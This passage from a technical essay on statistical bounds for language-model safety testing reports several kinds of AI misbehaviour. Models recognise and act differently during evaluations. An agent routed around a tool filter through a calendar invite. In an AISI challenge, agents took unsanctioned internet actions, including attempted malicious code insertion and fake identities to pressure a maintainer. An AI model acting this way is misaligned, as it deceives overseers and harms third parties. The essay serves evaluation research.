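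The bound still holds if the judge raises false alarms, but even a few prevent a result with no flagged failures. The judge in *SARSteer* would raise about 71 false alarms in 520 runs of a perfectly safe assistant. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, fewer than one in 100 of that judge's flags would be a real failure.

Red-teaming makes this worse, because an attack that tries many variants gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four open-weight models. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful, though it prints the percentages against the wrong counts. Four other judges then labelled equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from this set, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Combining their verdicts did not solve the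 problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. The set contains only answers that had already triggered one judge, so it is unusually hard and can't be used to estimate sensitivity. But attacks that make thousands of attempts produce many such cases. In one comparison, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

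Feng and colleagues correct for judge errors by having people label a small set of outputs. They use the labels to estimate s and f, then lower the failure rate at which a system passes to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. Their main example tests whether a failure rate is below 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judged runs. Rare failures are much harder to test for. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, a perfectly safe system would usually fail a test for a rate below 1%, however many runs the judge scored, because 314 safe answers are too few to estimate f precisely enough. By their formula, people would have to label about 8,200 safe answers to give such a system an even chance of passing with 10,000 judged runs. It would be far less work for people to read 299 outputs directly, which establishes the same bound if they find no failures.

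For rare failures, people can instead check every flagged run and leave the unflagged runs to the judge. In 10,000 runs of a safe system, the judge in *SARSteer* would raise about 1,370 flags. If people find no real failures among them, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / (10,000 × 0.984), or about 0.03%, where 0.984 is the judge's sensitivity. Reading 1,370 outputs chosen at random and finding no failures would give a bound of about 0.22%. The sensitivity used must be for the kind of failure in question, which the pharmacy could measure by giving the judge wrong doses from past incidents.

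### The suite passes

The 2009 formula is of little use when failures remain, as they often do in published evaluations of language models, including Anthropic's card for Claude 2. Under the formula, a class without a fault never fails, so a single failure raises the probability of a fault to 1 and the class counts at its full weight. A dosing class that failed in one of 500 runs would score 1,000, the same as one that failed in 250 of 500.

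Dividing classes into faulty and faultless may not work for a language model. Random sampling gives a very wide range of answers some probability, so there may be no class of input on which failure is impossible. If every class counts as faulty, p_e is 1 and no number of passes can lower it. The tester could instead call a class faulty only if its failure rate exceeds a tolerated level, much as Kaur compares an elevated rate with an acceptable one.

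The simpler fix is to estimate each class's failure rate. One failure in 500 independent runs gives an estimate of 0.2% and a 95% upper bound of about 0.95%. With 250 failures, the estimate is 50% and the bound is about 54%. The tester can also start with a prior for the class's failure rate, such as Beta(0.5, 49.5). Each failure adds 1 to the first number and each pass adds 1 to the second, so one failure and 499 passes give Beta(1.5, 548.5), which has a mean of 0.27%.

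Estimating a rate requires exact counts, and developers seldom publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. None of the documents showed how strongly the results were correlated.

### The tests resemble real use

An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of inputs in the suite. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking that mix to real use, a clean result places no limit on harm in deployment. Every failure could come from inputs that users send constantly but the suite almost never includes.

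One such assumption is that no input is more than C times as common in use as in the test. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and h(x) the chance that it leads to a failure. If P(x) ≤ C × Q(x) for every input, then

failure rate in use = Σ P(x) h(x) ≤ C × Σ Q(x) h(x) = C × failure rate in the test

The bound after n clean runs therefore grows from 3/n to 3C/n.

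Suppose the pharmacy's suite has 500 runs on children's doses and 20 on opening hours, while 90% of real questions are about opening hours and 10% about doses. Opening hours make up 3.8% of the suite, so C is about 23, provided that the questions within each category resemble real ones. If all 520 runs pass, the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 13%. Dosing questions are about 0.1 times as common in real use as in the suite, so at most about 0.06% of all real questions lead to a wrong dose. A suite that concentrates on severe failures can therefore give a low bound on their rate even when its bound on the overall failure rate is high.

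No finite C exists if users do something that the suite never includes. Agents are especially prone to this problem. Huo and colleagues say that agent frameworks rarely let testers simulate problems such as a slow tool or an unreachable service. They also cite evidence that only 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, performance and resilience.

Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with real queries measures only distances between texts, so it does not provide a value for C. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them would not approximate ordinary use well. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of these that could settle the question. Even if one existed, no limit based on past use would cover a determined attacker who sends only the single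 worst prompt.

A provider with usage logs can estimate each category's share of use, calculate a separate bound for each category, and add the bounds weighted by those shares. An outside tester usually has to ask for the shares or state an assumed C with the result.

### The system behaves the same when tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish an evaluation from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its scores on that test will be too favourable.

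Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, assuming it answers honestly. They did not test whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

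Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models on a test of honesty, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model knew it was being tested. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the models' activations, with an accuracy above 0.7 on the same scale. The classifier's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, so searching the outputs for such remarks does not reliably find the affected runs.

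The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that removing awareness also increased misbehaviour in experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

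In contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which could explain why results differ between models. A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, since Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

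Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests as tests and never fails them. Only (1 − a) × n of the n runs then provide evidence, and the upper bound becomes 3 / (n × (1 − a)). If the model recognises 90% of 520 tests, the bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to 5.6%, provided that the tests it does not recognise are typical of the rest. If it recognises them all, there is no bound. Kaur argues that if the model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, extra prompts reveal more about that strategy and little about behaviour in use.

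Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

A black-box tester cannot fully correct for a model that behaves differently in tests. Researchers trained one model to do this, then used access to its internals to make it act as it would with real users. Other researchers build tests from real conversations by replacing the model's last reply with a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, but traces of the original model still affected how test-like the conversation seemed. A tester can at least report how recognisable the suite is as a test, as Li and colleagues recommend, and the system's owner can compare the test results with the failure rate in live use.

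The table lists each assumption with its status and the best available repair.

| Assumption | Status for language models and agents | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in a class behave alike | False. The score is too low if the chosen wording is unusually safe | Draw a new wording for every run, and vary tool responses for agents |
| Faults are independent | Usually false. With a shared weakness, the score is too high after passes and too low after a failure | Give shared causes their own probabilities, or report the range |
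| The failure probability is known and constant | False. Ignoring the spread makes the score too low | Average over a spread of values, and retest after updates |
| The judge is right | False, by an amount that depends on the subject and the attack | Divide the bound by the judge's sensitivity, and have people check every flag |
| The suite passes | Often false. The formula cannot distinguish rare failures from common ones | Estimate a failure rate for each class |
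| The tests resemble real use | Usually false, and impossible to guarantee against attackers | Multiply the bound by a stated C, or weight each category by its use |
| The system behaves the same when tested | Uncertain. Models can often recognise tests, but the effect on behaviour varies | No complete repair. Report how recognisable the suite is, and compare with live use |

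## Bounding expected harm when failures differ in severity

The upper bounds calculated so far count a curt reply and a dangerous dose as one failure each. To take severity into account, an owner can bound the *expected harm* per run, which adds up, over all kinds of failure, the severity weight times the failure rate:

expected harm = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Unlike remaining risk, expected harm depends on how often users would experience each failure. *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation* (Gutjahr, 1995) proposes measuring a program's unreliability by essentially this quantity, the expected cost of failures under the use distribution.

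### Why the bound depends on the worst possible failure

Severity is easy to include in an average, because each weight simply multiplies a probability, as it does in Stoelinga and Timmer's formula. It is much harder to include in a bound. Suppose 1,000 independent runs all pass. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, but the runs say nothing about how bad the remaining failures would be, and all of them could be of the worst kind. The bound on expected harm is therefore

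upper bound on the failure rate × highest possible severity weight

If the worst failure has a weight of 1,000, the bound is 3.0 per run. No calculation can lower it without more information, because a system that has the worst failure in 0.3% of runs, and no other failures, has an expected harm of 3.0 per run and still passes all 1,000 runs about 5% of the time.

### A suite that finds some failures

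Now suppose the 1,000 runs include 20 minor failures and two serious ones, but no catastrophic ones.

| Severity | Weight | Failures | Estimated harm per run | Upper bound on harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Serious | 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Catastrophic | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 4.09 |
| Total | | | 0.04 | 4.2 |

To be 95% confident that all three bounds hold, the tester calculates each at about 98.3% confidence, so that the three chances of error add up to 5%. The resulting bound on total expected harm is about 100 times the estimate, and 97% of it comes from the kind of failure the suite never found.

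The estimate has the opposite weakness, because it treats catastrophic failures as impossible. If one run in 10,000 fails catastrophically, those failures add 0.1 to the expected harm, which is more than twice the whole estimate. About 90% of 1,000-run suites would contain no such failure. Most of the others would contain one, which would raise the estimate above 1.

The tester can lower the bound by dividing the 5% unevenly, but has to choose the division before seeing the results. Allowing a 4.5% chance of error for catastrophic failures and 0.25% for each of the other kinds reduces the bound from 4.2 to 3.2. Reducing the catastrophic part of the bound to 0.04, the size of the estimate, would take about 75,000 runs without a catastrophic failure.

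This kind of bound is also a poor way to compare systems. A second system with 200 minor and 20 serious failures in 1,000 runs would have an estimated harm of 0.4, ten times the first system's, but its bound would be only about 4.6.

### Allocating tests by use and severity

The bound can be much lower if the severity of a failure depends on the class of input. Suppose that 90% of the questions to the pharmacy's assistant are about opening hours, 9% are about refunds and 1% are about children's doses. A wrong answer has a weight of 1 for opening hours, 10 for refunds and 1,000 for children's doses, and a question about opening hours can never lead to a wrong dose.

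For each class c, let u_c be its share of use, w_c the weight of its failures, p_c its failure rate and n_c its number of tests. Expected harm is the sum of u_c × w_c × p_c. The probability that every test passes is at most exp(−Σ n_c p_c), which falls below 5% once Σ n_c p_c exceeds ln 20, or about 3.0. After a clean result, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that Σ n_c p_c is no more than ln 20. Each class contributes (u_c w_c / n_c) × n_c p_c to the expected harm, so

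expected harm ≤ ln 20 × the largest value of u_c w_c / n_c

If one class has a higher ratio than the others, moving tests to it lowers the bound. The best suite therefore has the same ratio in every class, with tests allocated in proportion to each class's share of use times its severity. For the pharmacy, these products are 0.9, 0.9 and 10. The table compares four ways to allocate 1,000 tests when every test passes.

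| Tests in proportion to | Opening hours | Refunds | Doses | Bound from the formula | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 900 | 90 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Severity | 1 | 10 | 989 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| Neither (equal numbers) | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Use times severity | 76 | 76 | 848 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The formula overstates the bound when a class has very few tests, so the exact bounds for the first two suites are lower. The best allocation still lowers the bound from 3.0 to 0.035 without any extra tests. The bound then depends on the average weight across use (11.8 here) rather than the maximum (1,000).

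Allocating tests by severity alone does badly because it assigns only one test to opening hours, which account for 90% of use, and a single test provides almost no information about them. Even an equal split does far better than allocating tests in proportion to use, which assigns only ten to doses.

Unlike the rule that minimises remaining risk, the method needs no estimate of how likely each fault was before testing, but it does depend on the shares of use. If dosing questions make up 3% of real use instead of 1%, the last suite's bound triples to about 0.11.

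If the suite finds failures, the tester can instead bound each class separately, weight the bounds by use and severity, and add them, but the result is less precise. Even with no failures, this gives about 0.14 for the last suite's three classes, four times the bound from treating the suite as a whole.

*On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing* (Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, 1993) extended an earlier reliability model to include the cost of errors, and compared random and partition testing by their upper confidence bounds on cost-weighted performance.

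### When any prompt can lead to any failure

The allocation rule fails if a harmless-looking input can lead to the worst kind of failure. This is a particular problem for agents with tools. An agent that can edit the pharmacy's records might delete them while changing a delivery date, so every class needs the maximum weight of 1,000. The best allocation is then proportional to use, and the bound returns to 3.0. A tester who followed the rule and ran only 76 tests on questions about opening hours would have a bound of about 35, nearly 12 times as high.

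An owner can partly restore the condition by restricting which tools an agent can use for each kind of task. To set the weights, the owner would then need to know the worst that the remaining tools can do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) provides a suitable severity scale, which grades a run by the worst action the agent carried out for an attacker.

| Level | Worst action in the run |
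|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
| 1 | A harmful attempt that a control blocked |
| 2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| 3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| 4 | An action that reached another person or shared data |
| 5 | An action that expanded someone's access |
| 6 | A series of harmful actions that became more severe |

Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to an office agent with 24 tools. Fourteen of them only read data and cannot exceed level 0. Creating a file can reach level 2, deleting one can reach level 3, and sharing one can reach level 5. An agent without the sharing tool would therefore seem to have a lower maximum level.

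But agents can find other ways to produce the same result. Owiredu-Ashley tested GPT-4o mini in 55 runs containing malicious instructions, with a filter that removed dangerous tools. The benchmark's check recorded no successful attacks because it detected only emails to the attacker. But in one run, the agent had no email tool and put the message in a calendar event and invited the attacker, which is a level 4 action. Counting that run raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 5.3% to 8.3%. The owner also has to consider combinations of tools, because a series of permitted actions can reach level 6.

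### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

A severity-weighted score may be based on very few observations, as one incident shows. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs.

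| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | 95% interval for the rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The run is the better unit here because, according to AISI, the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Even the runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty. They also apply only to this challenge under these settings, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

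The actions varied greatly in severity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. Other actions included sending harmful files to real people and leaving public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

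Suppose an owner gives the run with the attempted code insertion a weight of 1,000 and each of the other nine failures a weight of 10. The estimated harm is then about 8.9 per run, and 92% of it comes from one run. The 95% interval for an event seen once in 122 runs is 0.02% to 4.5%, so that event's contribution could be anywhere from 0.2 to 45 per run. The upper end of this interval is more than 200 times the lower end, compared with less than four times for the overall failure rate.

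An owner would also have to decide whether to weight a failure by what happened or by what could have happened. Owiredu-Ashley's scale would rank the code insertion at level 1, because a maintainer blocked it, and the messages sent in support of it higher, at level 4, because they reached real people. For a release decision, it is more useful to weight a failure by what would follow if the attempt succeeded, because the next maintainer may be less careful.

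### Separate limits for each severity

An owner can avoid combining severities by setting a limit for each one. In the suite with 20 minor and two serious failures, the separate 95% upper bounds are 2.9% for minor failures, 0.63% for serious ones and 0.30% for catastrophic ones. For all three to hold at once with 95% confidence, the bounds rise to about 3.2%, 0.77% and 0.41%.

Separate limits for each severity group need no numerical weights, only agreement about which failures belong in which group. They also show which claims the suite cannot support. An owner who tolerates one catastrophic failure in 100,000 runs needs about 300,000 runs without one, whatever the results for minor failures. But separate limits do not rank two systems when one has more minor failures and the other has more serious ones.

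### Bounds that need only a known maximum

Some statistical bounds apply to any set of severity scores if the tester knows the highest possible score. The table shows several methods applied to the same 1,000 runs.

| Method | 95% upper bound on expected harm |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation (average plus 1.645 standard errors) | 0.064 |
| Separate bounds for each severity, added | 4.2 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the measured variance | 8.7 |
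| Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the maximum | 39 |

The normal approximation gives a low figure because it is based on the spread of the observed weights, and no failure of weight 1,000 occurred in the suite's runs. It is unsafe whenever the worst failures are too rare to appear in the sample. The two inequalities are valid, but they allow for any weight between 0 and 1,000, so they give higher bounds than a method that uses the three known weights.

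If nobody can set a maximum on how severe a failure could be, no finite bound on expected harm is possible, because a system could pass every test and still have an extremely rare failure of unlimited severity.

### Tail averages

Averaging over all runs can also hide severe failures among many harmless answers. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

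Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* to decide which answers a model may give. An automatic classifier scores each answer for toxicity, and the system withholds answers that score above a cut-off. They use a sample of human ratings to choose the cut-off, so that the tail average of those ratings stays below a target with 95% confidence. The human and automatic scores do not need to agree, but if they agree poorly, the system has to generate and reject more answers.

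The experiment used 10,000 prompts with answers from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and another classifier in place of human raters. All three ways of calculating the upper bound that were compared kept the tail average below the target on new prompts. One relies on an approximation that becomes accurate as the sample grows. It came closest to the target, so it rejected the fewest answers. The other two are valid for any sample size but more cautious.

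A tail average still depends on the failures that occurred during testing. In the example with 1,000 runs, the worst 1% were two serious failures and eight minor ones, with an average weight of 2.8. If 0.1% of runs failed catastrophically, the true average would be above 100, but 37% of suites of that size would contain no catastrophic failure.

The methods that are valid for any sample size deal with this by assuming the maximum score for the part of the tail that the sample is too small to resolve. With 1,000 runs, the simpler method assumes the maximum for the worst 4.3%. Its bound on the average of the worst 1% is therefore 1,000, which is just the maximum possible score. The method works better for toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, because the worst possible score is not hundreds of times higher than an ordinary bad one.

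### Scores from a judge

Testers often ask a language model to grade severity, but many then reduce the grade to a pass or a fail. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests mental-health counselling, counts a conversation as a failure if its severity score is 2 or more. Angell and colleagues used a judge that returns one of five values from 0 to 1, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. Their "tail risk" is therefore the probability of a harmful answer, with no extra weight for the worst answers.

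Keeping the full score is not enough, because most scales only rank failures. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) grades answers from 1, for mildly inappropriate, to 5, for extremely harmful. Averaging these grades would count one extremely harmful answer the same as five mildly inappropriate ones. An owner who disagrees has to replace the grades with weights that reflect how much worse one failure is than another.

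Some scales combine severity with likelihood. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers graded unsafe answers on four levels that reflect both. They found that models trained to give a safe partial answer made milder mistakes than models trained to refuse outright, a difference that a failure rate alone would not show. But their highest level includes both severe harms and moderate harms that are very likely, so a tester cannot convert it into a single weight without further judgement. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses separate seven-point scores for severity and for how likely a particular user is to come to harm.

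Errors in grading severity matter most at the top of the scale. Owiredu-Ashley compared three judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a program that graded actions by fixed rules. The judges gave the same level as the program in 86% to 97% of 188 runs, and their average errors were below 0.4 of a level, but all three graded every level 6 run as level 4.

If each level weighs ten times as much as the one below, that mistake understates the harm of those runs by a factor of 100. Only one of the 50 attacked runs of GPT-4o mini without a defence was level 6, but grading it as level 4 would remove 76% of the total weighted harm. A tester should therefore measure a judge's accuracy separately for the most severe failures, since high overall agreement may come mostly from easy cases.

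### Who sets the weights

The people who build an evaluation often choose its weights. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, search for attacks that maximise a weighted score over six threat categories, with weights that sum to 1. Their search found 47 vulnerabilities in one open-weight model, 21 of them high-severity. A different owner could reasonably choose other weights and direct the search towards different attacks.

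The evaluation's designers can advise on which failures are possible, but whoever is responsible for the consequences should set the weights. For the pharmacy, management would set them with advice from pharmacists, and a regulator might set a minimum weight for failures that could injure customers. Weights can also vary with the user. The scale in *Safe for Whom?* rates advice to take on major debt as almost certain to harm someone with no income, though the same advice might do little harm to someone wealthy. If each class of failure has only one weight, whoever sets it needs to decide whether it represents an average user or a vulnerable one.

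Only the ratios between weights affect a comparison, since doubling every weight doesn't change any ranking. The pharmacy can set a ratio by asking how many wrong answers about refunds it would accept to prevent one dangerous dose. If the answer is 100, a dangerous dose should have 100 times the weight of a wrong refund answer. The pharmacy should set the weights before seeing the results, because someone who already prefers one system or suite can usually find weights that favour it.

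### How much the ranking depends on the weights

The best suite for one set of weights may be a poor choice for another. The next table uses the formula to compare three of the pharmacy's suites as the weight on a wrong dose changes and the other weights stay the same.

| Tests on opening hours, refunds and doses | w = 10 | w = 100 | w = 1,000 | w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 90, 10 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 30 |
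| 333, 333, 334 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 76, 76, 848 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.35 |

Equal numbers of tests give a smaller bound than testing in proportion to use, whatever the weight. Between equal numbers and 848 dosing tests, the suite with the smaller bound changes at a weight of about 400. An owner who is sure that the weight is at least 1,000 can therefore choose between these suites without knowing its exact value.

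When the weight is uncertain, overestimating it raises the bound less here than underestimating it. If the true weight is 100, choosing the suite with 848 dosing tests instead of equal numbers raises the bound by about 0.03. If the true weight is 10,000, choosing equal numbers raises it by about 0.55.

The ranking of systems can be even more sensitive. Owiredu-Ashley tested *spotlighting*, a defence that marks text from outside sources so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. GPT-4o mini was attacked in 50 runs with the defence and 50 without it.

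| Defence | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Spotlighting | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 |

Spotlighting lowered the benchmark's attack success rate from 48% to 40%. There were six fewer runs at level 4 with spotlighting, but one more at each of the two highest levels, 5 and 6. If level 0 has no weight and each higher level weighs r times as much as the one below, spotlighting reduces weighted harm only when r + r² is less than 6, that is, when r is less than 2. If r is 10, the runs with spotlighting cause about 1.8 times as much weighted harm as those without it.

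Owiredu-Ashley concludes that spotlighting can make the worst outcomes worse, but the evidence is thin. Three runs reached the two highest severity levels with spotlighting, and one did without it. If spotlighting had no effect on such runs, a split at least this unfavourable to it would occur by chance about 31% of the time. An owner who gives these levels large weights would need many more runs before deciding whether to use spotlighting, because the decision depends almost entirely on those four runs.

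## When to stop, what to report, and how long a fixed suite stays useful

An owner whose choice of defence depends on four severe failures will want to keep testing and needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule is to fix the number of runs and the number of allowed failures before the first run, using sample sizes like those given earlier. The stated confidence is then correct, but stopping as soon as the results look good enough would make it wrong.

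### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose the pharmacy wants to show that its assistant fails on fewer than 1% of dosing questions, and plans to pass it if 299 runs produce no failures. One run fails, so the tester extends the suite to 473 runs, the size that allows one failure. After a second failure they extend it to 628, and after a third to 773. Each plan gives 95% confidence if the tester chooses it in advance. The table shows what happens when the tester moves from one plan to the next and the assistant's true failure rate is 1%, which means it should not pass.

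| The assistant passes with | Chance of passing if this was the only plan | Chance of having passed by this point |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 299 runs | 5% | 5.0% |
| One failure in 473 | 5% | 7.6% |
| Two failures in 628 | 5% | 9.3% |
| Three failures in 773 | 5% | 10.7% |

Three extensions more than double the chance of a wrong pass. If the tester could keep extending the test without limit, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% would be certain to pass eventually.

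### A rule that allows a look after every run

A tester who wants to check the results as they come in can use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester first chooses an unacceptable failure rate, here 1%, and an acceptable one, here 0.1%. A score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1. When the score reaches 20, the tester stops and claims that the failure rate is below 1%. The score is the inverse of Kaur's likelihood ratio, updated after every run.

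If an unacceptable assistant has a failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. At higher failure rates, it shrinks on average. In either case, a score that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a wrong claim is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks the score.

| Failures so far | Runs needed with a fixed plan | Runs needed with the sequential rule |
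|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The extra runs let testers check results as they come in. With such checks, an assistant that fails in 0.1% of runs would always pass eventually, after about 445 runs on average. The fixed plan of 473 runs would reject it 8% of the time.

The tester can also stop and reject the assistant when the score falls to 1/20, which happens if two of the first 179 runs fail. This rule wrongly rejects an assistant with a 0.1% failure rate at most 5% of the time.

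The rule needs independent trials in random order. If the easy questions came first, the suite might stop before reaching the hard ones. The tester also shouldn't report the share of failures at the stopping point as an estimate of the failure rate, because the suite stops soonest when the early runs happen to be clean.

### The chance of finding something new

A tester who keeps finding failures may care less about the overall failure rate than about whether more testing would reveal new kinds of failure. The same problem arises in *fuzzing*, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so each security researcher decided when to stop,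 mostly from experience.

Böhme proposed borrowing a formula from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

chance that the next test shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of tests

Suppose the pharmacy draws 2,000 questions at random, runs each one once and sorts the failures into types. If 14 types have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next random question reveals a new type is 14 / 2,000, or 0.7%. Because the questions were drawn at random, each of the 2,000 tests was equally likely to come last. The last test reveals a new type only if no other test showed that type, which is true of 14 of them.

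Other formulas in the paper estimate the value of further testing. If 14 types have appeared exactly once and seven exactly twice, the estimated number still unseen is 14² / (2 × 7) = 14. Another 2,000 tests should reveal about nine of these and lower the discovery rate to about 0.26%. The owner can compare that gain with the cost of the runs, but the five or so types still missing could include the most severe one.

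If no test has failed, the first failure would be a new type of behaviour, so Böhme uses the discovery rate as an upper bound on the chance that the next test fails. To estimate that rate, the tester has to sort acceptable behaviour into types, such as the sequence of tools that an agent called. If 14 such types had each appeared only once in 2,000 clean runs, the bound would again be 0.7%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% from the same runs, with a stated confidence level, so the discovery rate is more useful once failures have appeared.

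The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts failures into types. If every differently worded wrong answer counts as its own type, almost every failure belongs to a type seen only once, and more testing barely lowers the estimate. The tester should define the types before the first run.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) checked the estimates by fuzzing six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of tests grew. Software can identify each type automatically in conventional programs like these. A tester can also apply the formula to a language model without access to its internals, but a person or a judge then has to assign the types. Misclassified failures can add to the count of types seen once.

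### Why adaptive red-teaming breaks the estimate

The formula assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, regardless of what earlier tests showed. A red-teamer who finds a working attack usually tries variations of it. Suppose they follow up ten of the pharmacy's 14 single sightings with one variation each, and all ten succeed. Only four types now have a single sighting, and the estimate falls from 0.7% to 4 / 2,010, or 0.2%, although none of the ten extra tests searched for new types. Repeating prompts in a fixed suite has the same effect. A red-teamer who drops each attack as soon as it works causes the opposite error, because those types stay at one sighting and keep the estimate high.

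The fuzzer in Böhme's experiments also adapted its inputs to earlier results, and the estimates still worked fairly well. But fuzzers make far more attempts than red teams. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote. In a campaign of 2,000 attempts, ten follow-ups are enough to distort the estimate.

Böhme distinguishes between test results that vary because each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, as when a model samples its tokens, and results that vary because something has changed between runs, such as the files that one agent leaves for the next. The statistics apply only to the first kind of variation. To prevent the second, testers can use virtual machines to restore the entire environment to the same saved state before every run.

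### Retesting after a fix

Suppose a tester finds a question to which the assistant gives the adult dose in 2% of runs, and the developers change the assistant's instructions. A single pass afterwards is almost no evidence that the change worked, because the old version would have passed 98% of the time. The tester needs 149 passes in a row on that question before an unrepaired fault would have less than a 5% chance of staying hidden.

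Even 149 passes show only that the system now handles this question. The developers may have fixed its response to one wording and left the fault in place for parents who ask about another drug or give the child's age in months. To test the repair, someone who did not work on it should write new questions similar to the one that failed.

The tester also can't remove the failure from the count. One failure in 520 runs gives an upper bound of 0.91% on the failure rate, and a successful retest of that question does not lower the bound to the 0.57% that 520 runs without a failure would give. The tester needs new runs to support a claim about the repaired version.

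Repeated repair and retesting also raises the chance that an unreliable version passes. If ten successive versions all fail in 1% of runs and each faces 299 new runs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes with no failures. A reader who sees only that result will overestimate the system's reliability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It would also help to record each version of the system in the same way.

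### Prompts that developers have used

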